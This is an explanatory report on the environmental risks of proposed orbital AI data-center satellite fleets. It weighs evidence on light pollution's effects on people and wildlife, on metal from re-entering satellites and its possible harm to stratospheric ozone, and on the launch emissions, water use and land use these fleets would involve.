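Moving telescopes into space would help only if they went far enough from Earth. The Hubble Space Telescope orbits at roughly 500 km, below nearly all the planned satellites, so they would cross its view too. The James Webb Space Telescope is 1.5 million km away and never points toward Earth, so the satellites would stay out of its view. But its mirror is only 6.5 meters wide, while the mirror of the Extremely Large Telescope, under construction in Chile, will be 39 meters wide. No rocket in service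 or in development could launch a mirror that size in one piece.

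## Could the added light harm people and wildlife?

Biologists as well as astronomers objected to the plans. In 2026 the presidents of four societies for chronobiology, the study of the body's daily and seasonal clocks, wrote to the FCC about the added light. In March, sleep researchers made a similar case in Northwestern University's *Sleep experts warn proposed satellites could dramatically increase light pollution* (2026). Fred Turek, a neurobiologist there, explained that plants and animals tell the season from the length of the day, so light at night can make winter seem like summer. He cited London in the 1930s, where street lamps affected when birds bred.

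The July petition from DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility lists more possible harms, including poor sleep, several cancers, exhausted migrating birds, disturbed bats, and declining insects. The petitioners also cite an experiment in which artificial light reduced the diversity of grassland plants by up to 43 percent.

Most of this evidence comes from lamps on or near the ground, and the petitioners don't estimate how much light the satellites would add. Satellites could do harm by lighting the ground, as lamps do, or by disrupting the star patterns that some animals use to navigate, and the first effect is much easier to check.

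### Moonlight, street lamps and satellites

One lux is roughly the light that falls on a surface from a candle a meter away. The full Moon gives up to 0.3 lux. If its satellites were not dimmed, SpaceX's fleet would be about a fifth as bright as the full Moon, or about 0.06 lux.

The table shows the other brightness estimates converted in the same way. The satellite figures are for the full fleet when the rings are high, and for a surface that faces the light, so level ground would get less.

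| Source of light | Approximate lux |
|---|---|
| Residential street with lamps | 5–15 |
| Full Moon, high in a clear sky | 0.3 |
| SpaceX fleet, undimmed matte balls of 1,500 m² | 0.12 |
| SpaceX fleet, undimmed matte balls of 800 m² | 0.06 |
| SpaceX fleet, as bright as in the Rubin Observatory simulation | 0.006 |
| SpaceX fleet, dimmed as well as Starlink | 0.001 |
| Clear, moonless sky away from cities | 0.0005–0.001 |
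| SpaceX fleet, every satellite at magnitude 7 | 0.0004 |

Even without dimming, the fleet would give about a hundredth as much light as a street lamp. If SpaceX met its goal of magnitude 7, the fleet would add less light than a moonless sky already gives.

The light would also be brief at most latitudes. Bond University's *A new night sky* says satellites in low orbits reflect sunlight for about two hours after sunset and before sunrise.

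Unlike street lamps, which light only their own streets, satellites would light every forest and ocean under a clear sky. The astronomer Gaspar Bakos told Scientific American that there would be "no place to retreat" from them. For an animal in a remote place on a moonless evening, 0.06 lux would be about a hundred times the natural light.

### Sleep and cancer

Evening light delays sleep partly by suppressing melatonin, a hormone the body releases at night. *High sensitivity and interindividual variability in the response of the human circadian system to evening light* (Phillips et al., 2019) reports on 55 young adults exposed to light of 10 to 2,000 lux for several hours before bed. On average, about 25 lux halved their melatonin, but the level needed ranged from 6 lux in the most sensitive person to 350 lux in the least sensitive.

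Six lux is a hundred times the light the undimmed SpaceX fleet would produce. Most people would also be indoors under much brighter lamps while the evening ring was high, and asleep behind walls or curtains before dawn. Melatonin usually starts to rise about two hours before bedtime, and by then the rings would be low or gone for most people.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to moonlight. In *Moonstruck sleep*, Casiraghi and colleagues (2021) put activity trackers on members of Toba/Qom communities in Argentina, some of which had no electricity. People went to bed later and slept less on the nights before a full Moon, when the Moon is already up at dusk. An undimmed ring would also light the early evening. But the researchers found a similar pattern among students in Seattle, who could hardly have noticed moonlight amid the city's lights, so light may not fully explain the pattern.

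The petitioners' evidence on cancer has even less to do with satellites. They quote a United Nations report that found "strong evidence" that chronic exposure to light at night raises the risk of cancer, diabetes, obesity and heart disease. Much of the research behind such findings concerns night-shift workers, who spend hours under indoor lighting, or compares brightly lit districts with darker ones. The people being compared also differ in many other ways, and the more exposed groups receive far more light than a data center fleet would produce. The satellites therefore seem unlikely to cause measurable harm to human health through light on the ground.

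### Animals that notice less than moonlight

Many animals are far more sensitive to light than people are. *Light Pollution, Circadian Photoreception, and Melatonin in Vertebrates* (2019), a review by Grubisic and colleagues, puts the threshold for suppressing melatonin at 0.01 to 0.03 lux in fish and rodents. Light from the undimmed SpaceX fleet would exceed that threshold for an hour or two. At the brightness assumed in the Rubin simulation, the light would fall just short of the threshold, and with Starlink's level of dimming it would be at least ten times too faint to reach it.

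The best support for Turek's point about the seasons comes from birds. In *Artificial light at night advances avian reproductive physiology* (2013), Dominoni, Quetting and Partecke kept blackbirds under 0.3 lux of light at night for months. The light was only as strong as a full Moon, but it stayed on all night, every night. These birds became ready to breed almost a month earlier than birds kept in dark nights.

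The ring would give at most a fifth of that for a few hours. But those hours would come straight after dusk and before dawn in winter, when enough extra light would make the day seem longer to a wild bird. Whether 0.06 lux is enough is still unknown, but biologists could test it fairly easily with lamps.

Fireflies and glow-worms also depend on darkness, because they find mates by their own light. In Bird and Parker's *Low levels of light pollution may block the ability of male glow-worms to locate females* (2014), a few tenths of a lux was enough to keep males from finding artificial females. That is close to full moonlight and several times the light of the undimmed fleet. Many fireflies are active in summer, when the rings would be low in the sky by nightfall at middle latitudes, but SpaceX's 30-degree shells would still be up, particularly in the tropics.

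Other findings on the petitioners' list probably don't apply to light from orbit at all. Fabian and colleagues used high-speed cameras in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (2024) to show that moths circle a street lamp partly because flying insects turn their backs to the brightest light around. This keeps an insect upright when the brightest light is the sky above it, but makes it loop or stall near a lamp. A ring of satellites would shine from above, as the sky does, so it probably wouldn't disorient insects in this way.

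The petitioners also name two endangered seabirds, the Newell's shearwater and the Hawaiian petrel. Coastal lights attract their fledglings, which land on the ground and often can't take off again. This happens less around the full Moon, so more light from the sky wouldn't necessarily increase the danger.

### Steering by the stars

Satellites too faint to light the ground could still affect animals that navigate by the stars. In the 1960s the biologist Stephen Emlen put indigo buntings, small North American songbirds that migrate at night, in a planetarium during the migration season. The birds tried to fly in the right direction under a normal sky, and in the opposite direction when he reversed it.

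For *Celestial Rotation* (1970), Emlen raised young buntings under an artificial sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse instead of the Pole Star. In autumn they headed away from Betelgeuse, as if it marked north. The birds had learned which part of the sky stays still while the rest turns. Thousands of bright satellites crossing the sky in minutes might make that harder to learn, though young birds could also ignore anything that moves so fast.

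Some insects use the stars too. Dacke and colleagues (2013), in *Dung Beetles Use the Milky Way for Orientation*, fitted beetles with cardboard caps that blocked their view of the sky. These beetles wandered instead of rolling their dung balls in a straight line. In a planetarium, beetles without caps did almost as well with only the Milky Way as with the full starry sky.

A dung beetle needs only a steady mark for a few minutes, so a bright ring could help it. The Bogong moth has a harder task because it flies up to 1,000 km across Australia to caves it has never seen. In *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night*, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tethered moths under a projected sky and canceled out the Earth's magnetic field. The moths flew in the correct seasonal direction, turned around when the researchers rotated the sky by 180 degrees, and became disoriented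 when the stars were randomly arranged.

That last result comes closest to testing what satellites might do, but it is a weak test because the researchers removed the real star pattern, whereas satellites would be added to it. Outside the laboratory, the moths can also use the magnetic field, as can many migrating birds. Both already travel under clouds and under a full Moon, which hides most of the stars. Nobody seems to have tested any animal under a simulated ring.

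### Would dimming be enough?

SpaceX has responded to concerns about brightness by promising to dim the satellites to magnitude 7, a goal it presents as protection for optical astronomy. If it succeeds, the dimming would also resolve the problem of added light on the ground. Even Starlink's present level of dimming would probably be enough to prevent every effect that researchers have measured in the laboratory.

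The effect on star patterns is less certain, because astronomers chose the brightness goal of magnitude 7 to suit human eyes and telescopes. *Large or bright satellite constellations* estimates that if SpaceX's satellites were two magnitudes brighter than the goal, nearly 2,000 would be visible to the naked eye an hour after sunset, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 stars.

A fleet that met the goal could still be visible as a band. Insects have coarse vision and would see the satellites' combined light rather than separate points. If 50,000 satellites of magnitude 7 were packed into a fifth of the sky, they would roughly double the natural brightness of that area. Once twilight had faded, the band would look something like a second Milky Way to both people and beetles. More widely spread orbits would make it fainter.

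### Mirrors are a different case

Reflect Orbital's mirrors would light the ground on purpose. *The Brightened Night Sky Nobody Actually Wanted* (Thompson, 2026) describes a study that modeled a mirror 54 meters wide. To someone in its beam, the mirror would look about 40 times as bright as the full Moon. It would light a patch of ground several kilometers wide at roughly 12 lux, as much as a street lamp gives. From 14 km away, its scattered glow would still be brighter than moonlight.

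The research on street lamps therefore applies much better to mirrors than to data centers. A single mirror's beam would exceed every threshold in the animal experiments, as well as the 6 lux that halved melatonin in the most sensitive person. Northwestern University warned that mirrors could light whole cities as brightly as daylight. Matching a heavily overcast day would take about 80 mirrors aimed at the same place, and matching full sunshine would take thousands.

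Smithsonian magazine's *An Aerospace Startup Just Got Approval to Test Beaming Sunlight to Earth* quotes Ruskin Hartley, who runs DarkSky International, as saying that nobody knows how a space mirror would disturb wildlife, because nobody has tried one. He added that light at night has affected basically every nocturnal animal researchers have studied.

Mirrors might also injure eyes. The petitioners cite a technical report by Eric Bretschneider, which concludes that a reflection could damage the retina faster than a person can blink. That seems doubtful for the naked eye, because no part of a mirror can look brighter than the Sun's surface, and the eye blurs such a small image over a larger spot. A telescope would enlarge the image and remove that protection. The American Astronomical Society (2026) warned the FCC of a serious retinal hazard to amateur astronomers.

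### What people would lose

For many people, the main loss would be the sight of the stars. The petitioners cite Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander navigators, who cross the ocean without instruments by using a "star compass", a mental map of the horizon based on where particular stars rise and set. In the tropics, the rings would appear low in the west after dark and low in the east before dawn, so a navigator would have to pick out many of those stars through or just below the satellites.

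In the far north, people would see part of a ring for much of the long winter night. Boley and colleagues warn of "societal implications for high-latitude communities" but don't describe them. John MacDonald's book on Inuit astronomy, *The Arctic Sky* (1998), suggests what is at stake. Around Igloolik in northern Canada, people watched for the star Altair and its neighbor Tarazed before dawn in December as a sign that the Sun would return. An undimmed SpaceX satellite overhead would be about as bright as Altair, and there would be thousands of these satellites.

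Bond University points out that satellite approvals don't take cultural and spiritual effects into account. The effects on tourism are easier to put a price on. In a survey the petitioners cite, almost half of visitors to dark-sky parks said they might come less often if the night sky got worse. The petitioners also cite a projection of $5.8 billion in spending by visitors who come for the Colorado Plateau's dark skies.

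The new fleets would leave the middle of the night clear in most places. Novelly (2026), in *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it*, reported that they could make stargazing nearly impossible, which is too strong for those places. But the ring would be most prominent in the early evening in winter, when it gets dark before children go to bed.

The American Astronomical Society counts 100,000 to 200,000 amateur astronomers in the United States. Dimming the satellites would help them less than it would help people without equipment, because ordinary binoculars show stars several times fainter than magnitude 7. From a dark place, binoculars pointed at a tight ring of satellites could show more than 400 at once, even if every satellite met SpaceX's brightness goal.

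## What would burning satellites do to the upper atmosphere?

Satellites that burn up leave metal in the atmosphere, and making them dimmer would not change that. The FCC requires companies to remove satellites from low Earth orbit within five years of the end of their missions, and most fall into the atmosphere. Engineers increasingly design them to burn up as completely as possible so that no pieces hit anyone on the ground. A full SpaceX fleet would put far more metal into the air than researchers have measured or simulated.

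### From metal to acid droplets

A satellite enters the upper atmosphere at nearly 8 km a second, heating the air in front of it so much that the satellite's metal melts and vaporizes. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues, 2023) reports that this happens mostly between 70 and 40 km above the ground, along a path about 300 km long. Meteors also bring in metal, but most of it comes from grains smaller than a millimeter, which travel faster and vaporize between 110 and 75 km.

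Estimates of how much of a satellite vaporizes vary widely. Murphy and colleagues write that up to 90 percent can. *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry* (Ferreira, 2024) gives an average mass loss of 51 to 95 percent, and the July petitioners cite a study in which about 40 percent can survive as fragments.

Aluminum is the main metal in most satellites. Many researchers assume that its vapor turns into alumina, but Egan, Feng and colleagues expect mostly aluminum hydroxide, which, unlike alumina, contains hydrogen (*Modelling impacts of aluminium from ablated space debris on atmospheric chemistry*, 2025). Hawkins, Egan and colleagues point out that scientists still know little about how the particles form or how big they are at first (*Modelling the transport of ablated space debris particles in the atmosphere*, 2026). Their starting size affects how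 far they travel and how long they stay up.

Rain and wind clear pollution from the lower air within weeks, but there is no rain at these heights. In winter, air sinks over the poles and carries the particles down. In a simulation by Murphy and colleagues, particles began to collect between 15 and 30 km, at latitudes above 40 degrees, within months. FOD News reports that the particles need 20 to 30 years to sink into the stratosphere, but that figure may apply to tiny grains settling through still air.

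The faster estimate also fits the measurements better. Particles that aircraft collected in 2022 and 2023 had a higher ratio of lithium to aluminum than older samples, probably because engineers had begun using more lithium alloys and batteries. Such a recent change would hardly show up yet if the descent took decades.

As the particles fall, they stick to one another and to fine smoke from meteors. In the stratosphere, they end up inside the sulfuric acid droplets that form a thin natural haze there.

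### Metal over Alaska, lithium over Germany

Murphy and colleagues found spacecraft metal in these droplets. In February and March 2023, a NASA research plane flew from Fairbanks, Alaska, at altitudes of up to 19 km, where sinking winter air brings down material from much higher. An instrument on board vaporized more than 500,000 particles one at a time with a laser and identified the elements in each.

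About half of the acid droplets in the stratosphere outside the polar regions contain metals from meteors, in very consistent proportions. On the Alaska flights, about a fifth of the droplets with meteor metals had far more aluminum than meteors would explain. The researchers concluded that 10 percent, plus or minus 7 percentage points, of all stratospheric acid droplets above a certain size contain metal from spacecraft.

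There is good evidence that the aluminum came from spacecraft. Sodium, which is common in meteors but rare in spacecraft, did not rise with the aluminum. The ratio of copper to aluminum was 0.12, close to the 0.1 in an inventory of re-entering hardware. More than 200 particles contained niobium and hafnium in the same ratio as an alloy used in some rocket nozzles.

Spacecraft already add more of some metals to the upper atmosphere than nature does. Re-entering satellites and discarded rocket stages release about 210 tonnes of aluminum vapor a year, compared with about 20 tonnes from meteors. Murphy and colleagues suspect that silver in the particles comes from electronics, so a fleet of data centers might add more silver, copper and tin than today's satellites do.

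The researchers had not identified any definite effect of the metals on the stratosphere, and they thought the metals were unlikely to directly harm people or the environment at ground level. Re-entries release less than two tonnes of lead a year, while the United States alone emits more than 700 tonnes. Copper could be an exception, because if a tenth of the copper in one projection of future re-entries fell on Antarctica, it might double the amount in the snow.

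In a 2026 study cited by the July petitioners, *Measurement of a Lithium Plume*, Robin Wing and colleagues linked pollution high in the atmosphere to a particular re-entry. In northern Germany, they used a lidar, which fires laser pulses into the sky and records the light that returns. It detected about ten times the usual amount of lithium at a height of roughly 96 km, some 20 hours after the upper stage of a SpaceX rocket had fallen out of orbit. Using wind models, the researchers traced the lithium back to the rocket's path.

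According to FOD News, meteors bring about 80 grams of lithium a day to the whole planet, and one such rocket stage contains about 30 kg. A single re-entry could therefore release as much lithium as meteors bring in a year. Because the natural supply is so small, lithium from re-entries is unusually easy to detect. The study doesn't measure any effect on the air.

Tracing the plume back to the rocket was important because lithium levels also vary naturally. In 1962, researchers reported that lithium had increased after Soviet nuclear tests the previous October. Feng argues in *The potential environmental impact of emissions from aviation and space launches* (2026) that most of that increase could have been seasonal.

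### How metal could destroy ozone

The stratosphere still contains chlorine from the refrigerants and spray-can gases that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Most of this chlorine is in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not attack ozone. On a suitable surface, the two gases react with each other:

ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Sunlight then splits the Cl₂ into single chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many ozone molecules. In nature, the reaction that produces Cl₂ happens mainly on the icy clouds that form in the polar stratosphere in winter, which is why the ozone hole opens over Antarctica in spring. Alumina could provide another surface for it. Ferreira gives a 2 percent chance of a reaction each time a molecule hits the alumina. The reaction doesn't use up the alumina, so it could keep releasing chlorine for as long as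 it stays in the stratosphere.

If droplets of sulfuric acid coat a particle completely, the gases can't reach the alumina. Egan and colleagues found that their results were very sensitive to the particles' shape and to how much of the surface the acid covers, neither of which anyone has measured.

The danger should also decline with time. Feng expects atmospheric chlorine to return by about 2050 to its 1980 level, from before the ozone hole. SpaceX has until 2040 to launch its full fleet, so re-entries would peak when there was less chlorine to release than there is today.

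Re-entry can also destroy ozone even when no metal burns up. The heat makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which break down ozone. A reusable rocket that lands in one piece produces them too. Feng estimates that re-entries produce about 1,800 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year and launches about 220. Aircraft emit 2.5 to 3 million tonnes, but mostly much lower in the atmosphere.

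If nitrogen oxides from re-entry rose a hundredfold, they would still equal only 6 or 7 percent of what aircraft emit, but they would form in the upper part of the ozone layer or above it. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025), a modeling study, excluded nitrogen oxides from re-entry because the necessary data were not available.

### Warming, cooling and clouds

Alumina particles absorb infrared radiation, which warms the air around them. They also reflect sunlight, which cools the planet, and some researchers have considered spraying alumina into the stratosphere to counter global warming.

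Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the particles. In *Sensitivity analysis of radiative effects of alumina particles from spacecraft re-entries*, Bernlochner, Nützel and colleagues (2026) calculated that particles with a radius of about 10 nanometers would generally warm the planet, while particles ten times as wide would cool it under most conditions. Their results had the opposite signs from an earlier study's best estimates, but were within its range of uncertainty. Scientists therefore can't yet say whether alumina from satellites would warm or cool the Earth.

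The metals might also change clouds. Polar stratospheric clouds form on a small fraction of the particles in the air, so a few particles that freeze more easily could have a large effect. More of these clouds would provide more surfaces for the chlorine reaction. The evidence so far is weak. When Murphy and colleagues re-examined samples of high ice clouds from 2002, they found spacecraft metal in the ice, but not notably more often than meteor metal.

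Researchers know even less about the other metals. *Space Sustainability* (2026), a review, notes that chromium, nickel and copper speed up many chemical reactions, but that scientists have hardly studied how they behave in the cold, dry stratosphere. Murphy and colleagues say that at present concentrations, the metals could significantly affect chlorine only through a catalytic cycle, in which the same atoms take part in a reaction repeatedly.

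### A simulation of 60,000 satellites

The earlier study that Bernlochner and colleagues tested is the most detailed simulation of the effects on winds and temperatures. Chris Maloney and colleagues ran it for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which described the results in *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025). They assumed that satellites would release 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year by 2040, about as much as the natural dust that reaches the Earth from space each year. There might be 60,000 satellites in low Earth orbit by then.

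*Potential impacts of launch and orbital debris re-entry emissions* (Rosenlof and Maloney, 2024) describes how the model releases the alumina between 60 and 70 km and then tracks it around the globe. The researchers repeated the simulation with different particle sizes, which are unknown, and different re-entry latitudes, which affect where the particles go. Half of SpaceX's satellites would stay within about 30 degrees of the equator, so they would have to re-enter there too.

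In the simulations, 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes of alumina built up in the stratosphere outside the tropics. With 10,000 tonnes added each year, that implies a typical particle stays there for two to four years. Temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere near the South Pole changed by about 1.5°C, and the polar vortex, the ring of winter winds around the pole, slowed by about 10 percent.

A weaker vortex lets in warmer air, which makes it harder for polar clouds to form, so the ozone hole became smaller, the opposite of what the petitioners fear. However, in some versions of the simulation the northern vortex grew stronger, which would tend to favor ozone loss over the Arctic. The model also left out the chemistry of alumina and ozone, so it couldn't test the main concern. Maloney called the work a "baby step" and hopes to repeat it with chemistry.

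In this scenario, 60,000 satellites that each last five years would mean about 33 re-entries a day. NOAA's summary mistakenly gives the rate as one satellite every one to two days.

Egan and colleagues did include chemistry. They started with their estimate of today's levels, 0.96 tonnes of debris particles and 7.9 tonnes of meteor smoke a day, and increased the debris in line with forecasts. One forecast they cite is a more than tenfold rise in 15 years. They used the highest reasonable values for anything unmeasured, and found that the particles could significantly damage the ozone layer in winter and spring.

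At a European Space Agency workshop two weeks later, Egan, James and colleagues (2025) stated the result more firmly in *Impacts of space Debris ablation on Earth's Atmospheric System*, predicting significant changes to ozone if the debris increases as forecast. The more cautious version is easier to defend because laboratory measurements of the reaction rates could considerably reduce the predicted damage.

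### 200,000 re-entries a year

Neither group simulated anything close to a million satellites, and nobody seems to have published an atmospheric simulation of a data center fleet. The amount of alumina from such a fleet is easy to estimate roughly:

alumina per year = (N / L) × m × a × v × 1.89

N is the number of satellites, L is how long each one lasts, m is the mass of one satellite, a is the share of that mass that is aluminum, and v is the share that vaporizes. The last number in the formula accounts for the oxygen that aluminum picks up from the air, which nearly doubles its weight.

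Dividing a million satellites by a five-year life gives the petitioners' figure of 200,000 re-entries a year, or about 550 a day. According to Feng, about 120 Starlinks burned up in January 2025, or roughly four a day.

The mass of a data center satellite is a guess. Pultarova's *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (2026) cites estimates of up to 7.5 tonnes, compared with 0.8 tonnes for a Starlink V2 Mini. The 7.5-tonne figure is plausible, because a V2 Mini scaled up to 800 square meters would weigh about 6.4 tonnes. Two tonnes is optimistic, because a satellite of that size would then weigh less than a third as much per square meter as a V2 Mini.

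If aluminum makes up 35 percent of a satellite and three-quarters of that aluminum vaporizes, as assumed in the table, the resulting alumina weighs about half as much as the satellite. Other reasonable assumptions give anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths of the satellite's mass.

| Mass of one satellite | 0.8 tonnes | 2 tonnes | 7.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass re-entering per year | 160,000 t | 400,000 t | 1,500,000 t |
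| Compared with natural dust from space | 16 times | 39 times | 150 times |
| Alumina per year | 80,000 t | 200,000 t | 750,000 t |
| Compared with debris particles today | 230 times | 570 times | 2,100 times |
| Compared with Maloney's simulation | 8 times | 20 times | 75 times |

The figure for natural dust is Feng's estimate of 28 ± 16 tonnes a day, or about 10,000 tonnes a year. Given that uncertainty, the ratios in that row could be more than a third lower or more than twice as high.

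Pultarova writes that "tens or even hundreds of tons" of metal could re-enter each year, which is far too low for the satellites the article describes. If each satellite weighs 7.5 tonnes, about 4,100 tonnes from a full fleet would re-enter every day.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* errs in the other direction. It calls Maloney's 10,000 tonnes a year tiny beside Musk's goal of 1 to 10 million, but Musk's goal is for the mass SpaceX launches, and only part of that would become alumina.

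A company could reach the level of pollution that Maloney and colleagues simulated with far fewer than a million satellites. By the same arithmetic, about 50,000 two-tonne satellites would be enough, or 13,000 if each weighed 7.5 tonnes. Forethought's slow scenario, in which SpaceX launches enough computing to fill about 15,000 data center satellites in 2031, could therefore lead to that much pollution by the later 2030s.

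### Is "catastrophic" fair?

Nobody has yet measured any damage from the air pollution that the petitioners called "potentially catastrophic". Feng estimates that launches and re-entries currently change ozone by less than 0.1 percent. Maloney's simulation shows modest changes in wind and temperature. Egan and colleagues find serious ozone loss only when they assume the worst about what they don't know.

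The fear of a catastrophe therefore comes mostly from the size of the fleet. Multiplying Maloney's results by 20 or 75 would not give a sensible forecast. Particles collide and clump together more often when there are more of them, and larger particles fall faster, so the amount in the stratosphere would probably rise more slowly than the number of re-entries.

The chemistry could get worse, though, if there isn't enough sulfuric acid to coat all the alumina particles, because that would leave more bare alumina for the chlorine reaction. If particles stayed up for two to four years, as in Maloney's simulation, a full fleet would keep roughly 0.4 to 3 million tonnes of alumina in the stratosphere. In years without large eruptions, the natural haze contains very roughly half a million tonnes of sulfuric acid.

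In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. The fleet's alumina would weigh much less than that, but it would be there for as long as SpaceX kept replacing its satellites. At the upper end of the range, the alumina could plausibly have a measurable effect on the climate, though Bernlochner's work suggests that it could be either warming or cooling.

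"Potentially catastrophic" is therefore a fair description of the full fleet's risk, because nobody has ruled that outcome out. It would be wrong as a forecast, and it doesn't fit the first few thousand satellites. The petitioners' request for a study is easier to justify than their wording, because laboratory tests and simulations could answer many of the open questions before SpaceX launches most of its fleet.

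### SpaceX's plan to learn as it goes

In its March filing, SpaceX called the questions about re-entry reasonable and acknowledged gaps in the science. It said it was working with the National Science Foundation to improve models of how satellites burn up. It is also developing software to time some re-entries for when scientists are ready to measure them.

Wing and colleagues had to work out afterward where the lithium they detected had come from. With advance notice of a reentry, researchers could point lidars at a satellite whose exact contents they knew and send up aircraft to sample the particles. They could then measure the particle sizes and shapes that modelers now have to guess.

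SpaceX promised to start small and check for effects on the atmosphere before expanding. It didn't say how many satellites the first phase would include, or how much pollution or ozone loss would make it stop.

A satellite launched in 2028 would burn up in about 2033, and its metal could remain in the stratosphere until 2035 or later. By the time scientists could measure the effects of the first satellites, SpaceX might have launched several more years' worth, all of which would eventually have to come down. Aaron Boley, one of the astronomers who modeled the rings, told Pultarova that scientists have to understand the effects before a million satellites go up.

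SpaceX also argued that regulators had already settled the question. When the FCC licensed more Starlink satellites in 2022, it relied on two European Space Agency studies that found burning satellites had a negligible effect compared with other human activities. A federal appeals court upheld the decision. But the FCC made that finding a year before Murphy and colleagues published their measurements, and it was considering thousands of satellites rather than a million.

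Objections continued after the FCC's approval in November. The American Astronomical Society said it was also concerned about pollution from so many launches and re-entries (Grossman, 2026, *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*).

### Other materials, other ways down

Builders could use less aluminum. In 2024, Japanese researchers launched a small satellite with a wooden body, but a data center would still need metal for its electronics and much of its structure. Carbon fiber, which Forethought suggests for lighter radiators, contains no aluminum but might leave soot if it burned. Iron and magnesium already reach the stratosphere from meteors, but at 400,000 tonnes a year, the fleet would add far more of almost any metal its builders chose than arrives naturally.

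Murphy and colleagues point out that their instrument could detect some new metals in the stratosphere even if re-entries released less than 100 kg a year worldwide. Scientists would therefore soon know that a new material was there, but not whether it was harmful.

Satellites could also be built to survive re-entry, which would leave less of their metal in the air but bring more solid pieces down to the surface. NASA requires the chance that a re-entering object injures or kills someone to be below 1 in 10,000. If 200,000 satellites re-entered each year and each only just met that limit, they would cause about 20 casualties a year. SpaceX would therefore have to steer sturdier satellites into empty parts of the ocean, which takes fuel and working engines.

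SpaceX's plan to push some old satellites above 2,000 km would keep their metal out of the atmosphere but leave them in orbit. In November the FCC put off a decision on SpaceX's request, which covers satellites above 600 km, according to AiSeek's *FCC authorizes up to 1 million SpaceX Starmind satellites* (2026).

The simplest improvement would be to make each satellite last longer. A ten-year life would halve the number of launches and re-entries. But people in the industry told Pultarova they expect companies to replace the satellites every five years to install newer technology, so many could burn up while still working.

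## Would orbit be cleaner than the ground once launches are counted?

SpaceX wrote in its application that its fleet would save money and energy "while significantly reducing the environmental impact associated with terrestrial data centers", as quoted in Engadget's *Orbital AI data centers could work, but they might ruin Earth*. Starcloud estimates that a solar-powered data center in orbit could cause a tenth of the carbon emissions of one on the ground powered by natural gas, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*.

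### What orbit would save

Data centers on the ground used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use about 1,000 by 2030.

In the United States, some of the new supply burns gas, because developers can wait years for a grid connection and some install gas turbines on site instead. According to Forethought, xAI, the AI company that SpaceX has since acquired, reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of turbines in Memphis, Tennessee. A solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, and it needs no gas plant to take over at night. Reusable rockets would also spread the emissions from building each rocket over many flights.

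Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, sums up the rest of the pitch as "no grid queues, no water fights and no zoning boards". Local opposition is strong. In Heatmap News' latest poll, reported in *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!* (2026), 71 percent of respondents would oppose a data center near their home.

### Counting the launches

The number of launches depends on how heavy the satellites are and how much a rocket can carry:

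launches per year = (N / L) × (m / P)

N / L is the number of satellites replaced each year (200,000 for SpaceX's full fleet), m is the mass of one satellite and P is the rocket's payload. Forethought expects a fully reusable Starship to carry 150 tonnes. The table uses the full 150 tonnes, although folded panels and radiators might fill the cargo bay before the load reaches that mass. The last column compares the result with the world's 324 orbital launches in 2025.

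| Mass of one satellite | Satellites per launch | Launches per year | Compared with the world in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 tonnes (Starlink V2 Mini) | 187 | 1,070 | 3 times |
| 2 tonnes | 75 | 2,700 | 8 times |
| 7.5 tonnes | 20 | 10,000 | 31 times |

If each satellite weighed 7.5 tonnes, a Starship would have to take off every 53 minutes. US regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, and even the lightest satellites would require about seven times that many.

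Other estimates are mostly within this range. Scientific American's *It's time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations* estimates that maintaining a million satellites would take about 10 Starship launches a day, or 3,650 a year. *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Eloise Marais and Connor Barker, who study air pollution at University College London, calculated at least 5,000 a year. *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* cites an Ars Technica estimate of up to 15,300 a year. At that rate, each launch would carry only 13 satellites, or about 100 tonnes if each satellite weighs 7.5 tonnes.

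SpaceX's own target is similar. The company wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which Musk says would weigh a million tons. That would take 5,000 Starship launches a year if each carried 200 tonnes, or about 6,700 if each carried 150.

A full fleet of a million satellites would have roughly 270 to 510 gigawatts of power, while all data centers on the ground used an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025. Most of the fleet would therefore be new computing, and it would save emissions only where somebody would otherwise have built the same computing on the ground.

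### Water and land

Rocket launches use water too. A typical spaceport releases about two million liters per launch to protect the pad from heat and catch toxic dust, according to Open Forum's *AI in orbit?*. If every launch used that much, 10,000 launches a year would use 20 billion liters, which is less than 100 liters a year for each kilowatt of computing in orbit. A data center on the ground that evaporates one liter per kilowatt-hour uses 8,760 liters a year per kilowatt. Orbit therefore saves water, though Forethought thinks people exaggerate the harm from data centers' water use.

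The claim that orbital data centers would use less land also holds up. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centers on the ground would need 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers, mostly for the panels. Spaceports take up land too, sometimes in sensitive places. In August 2026 Louisiana's governor announced a SpaceX spaceport in the state's coastal marshes. The campaign group CSE opposes the project in *Will Starbase Louisiana get the backlash it deserves?* But a few spaceports would take up far less land than the solar farms.

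### Soot in the stratosphere

Starship burns methane with liquid oxygen, which produces mostly carbon dioxide and water vapor. Each launch burns about 1,030 tonnes of methane and releases about 2,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Ten thousand launches would release 28 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the world's emissions from fossil fuels.

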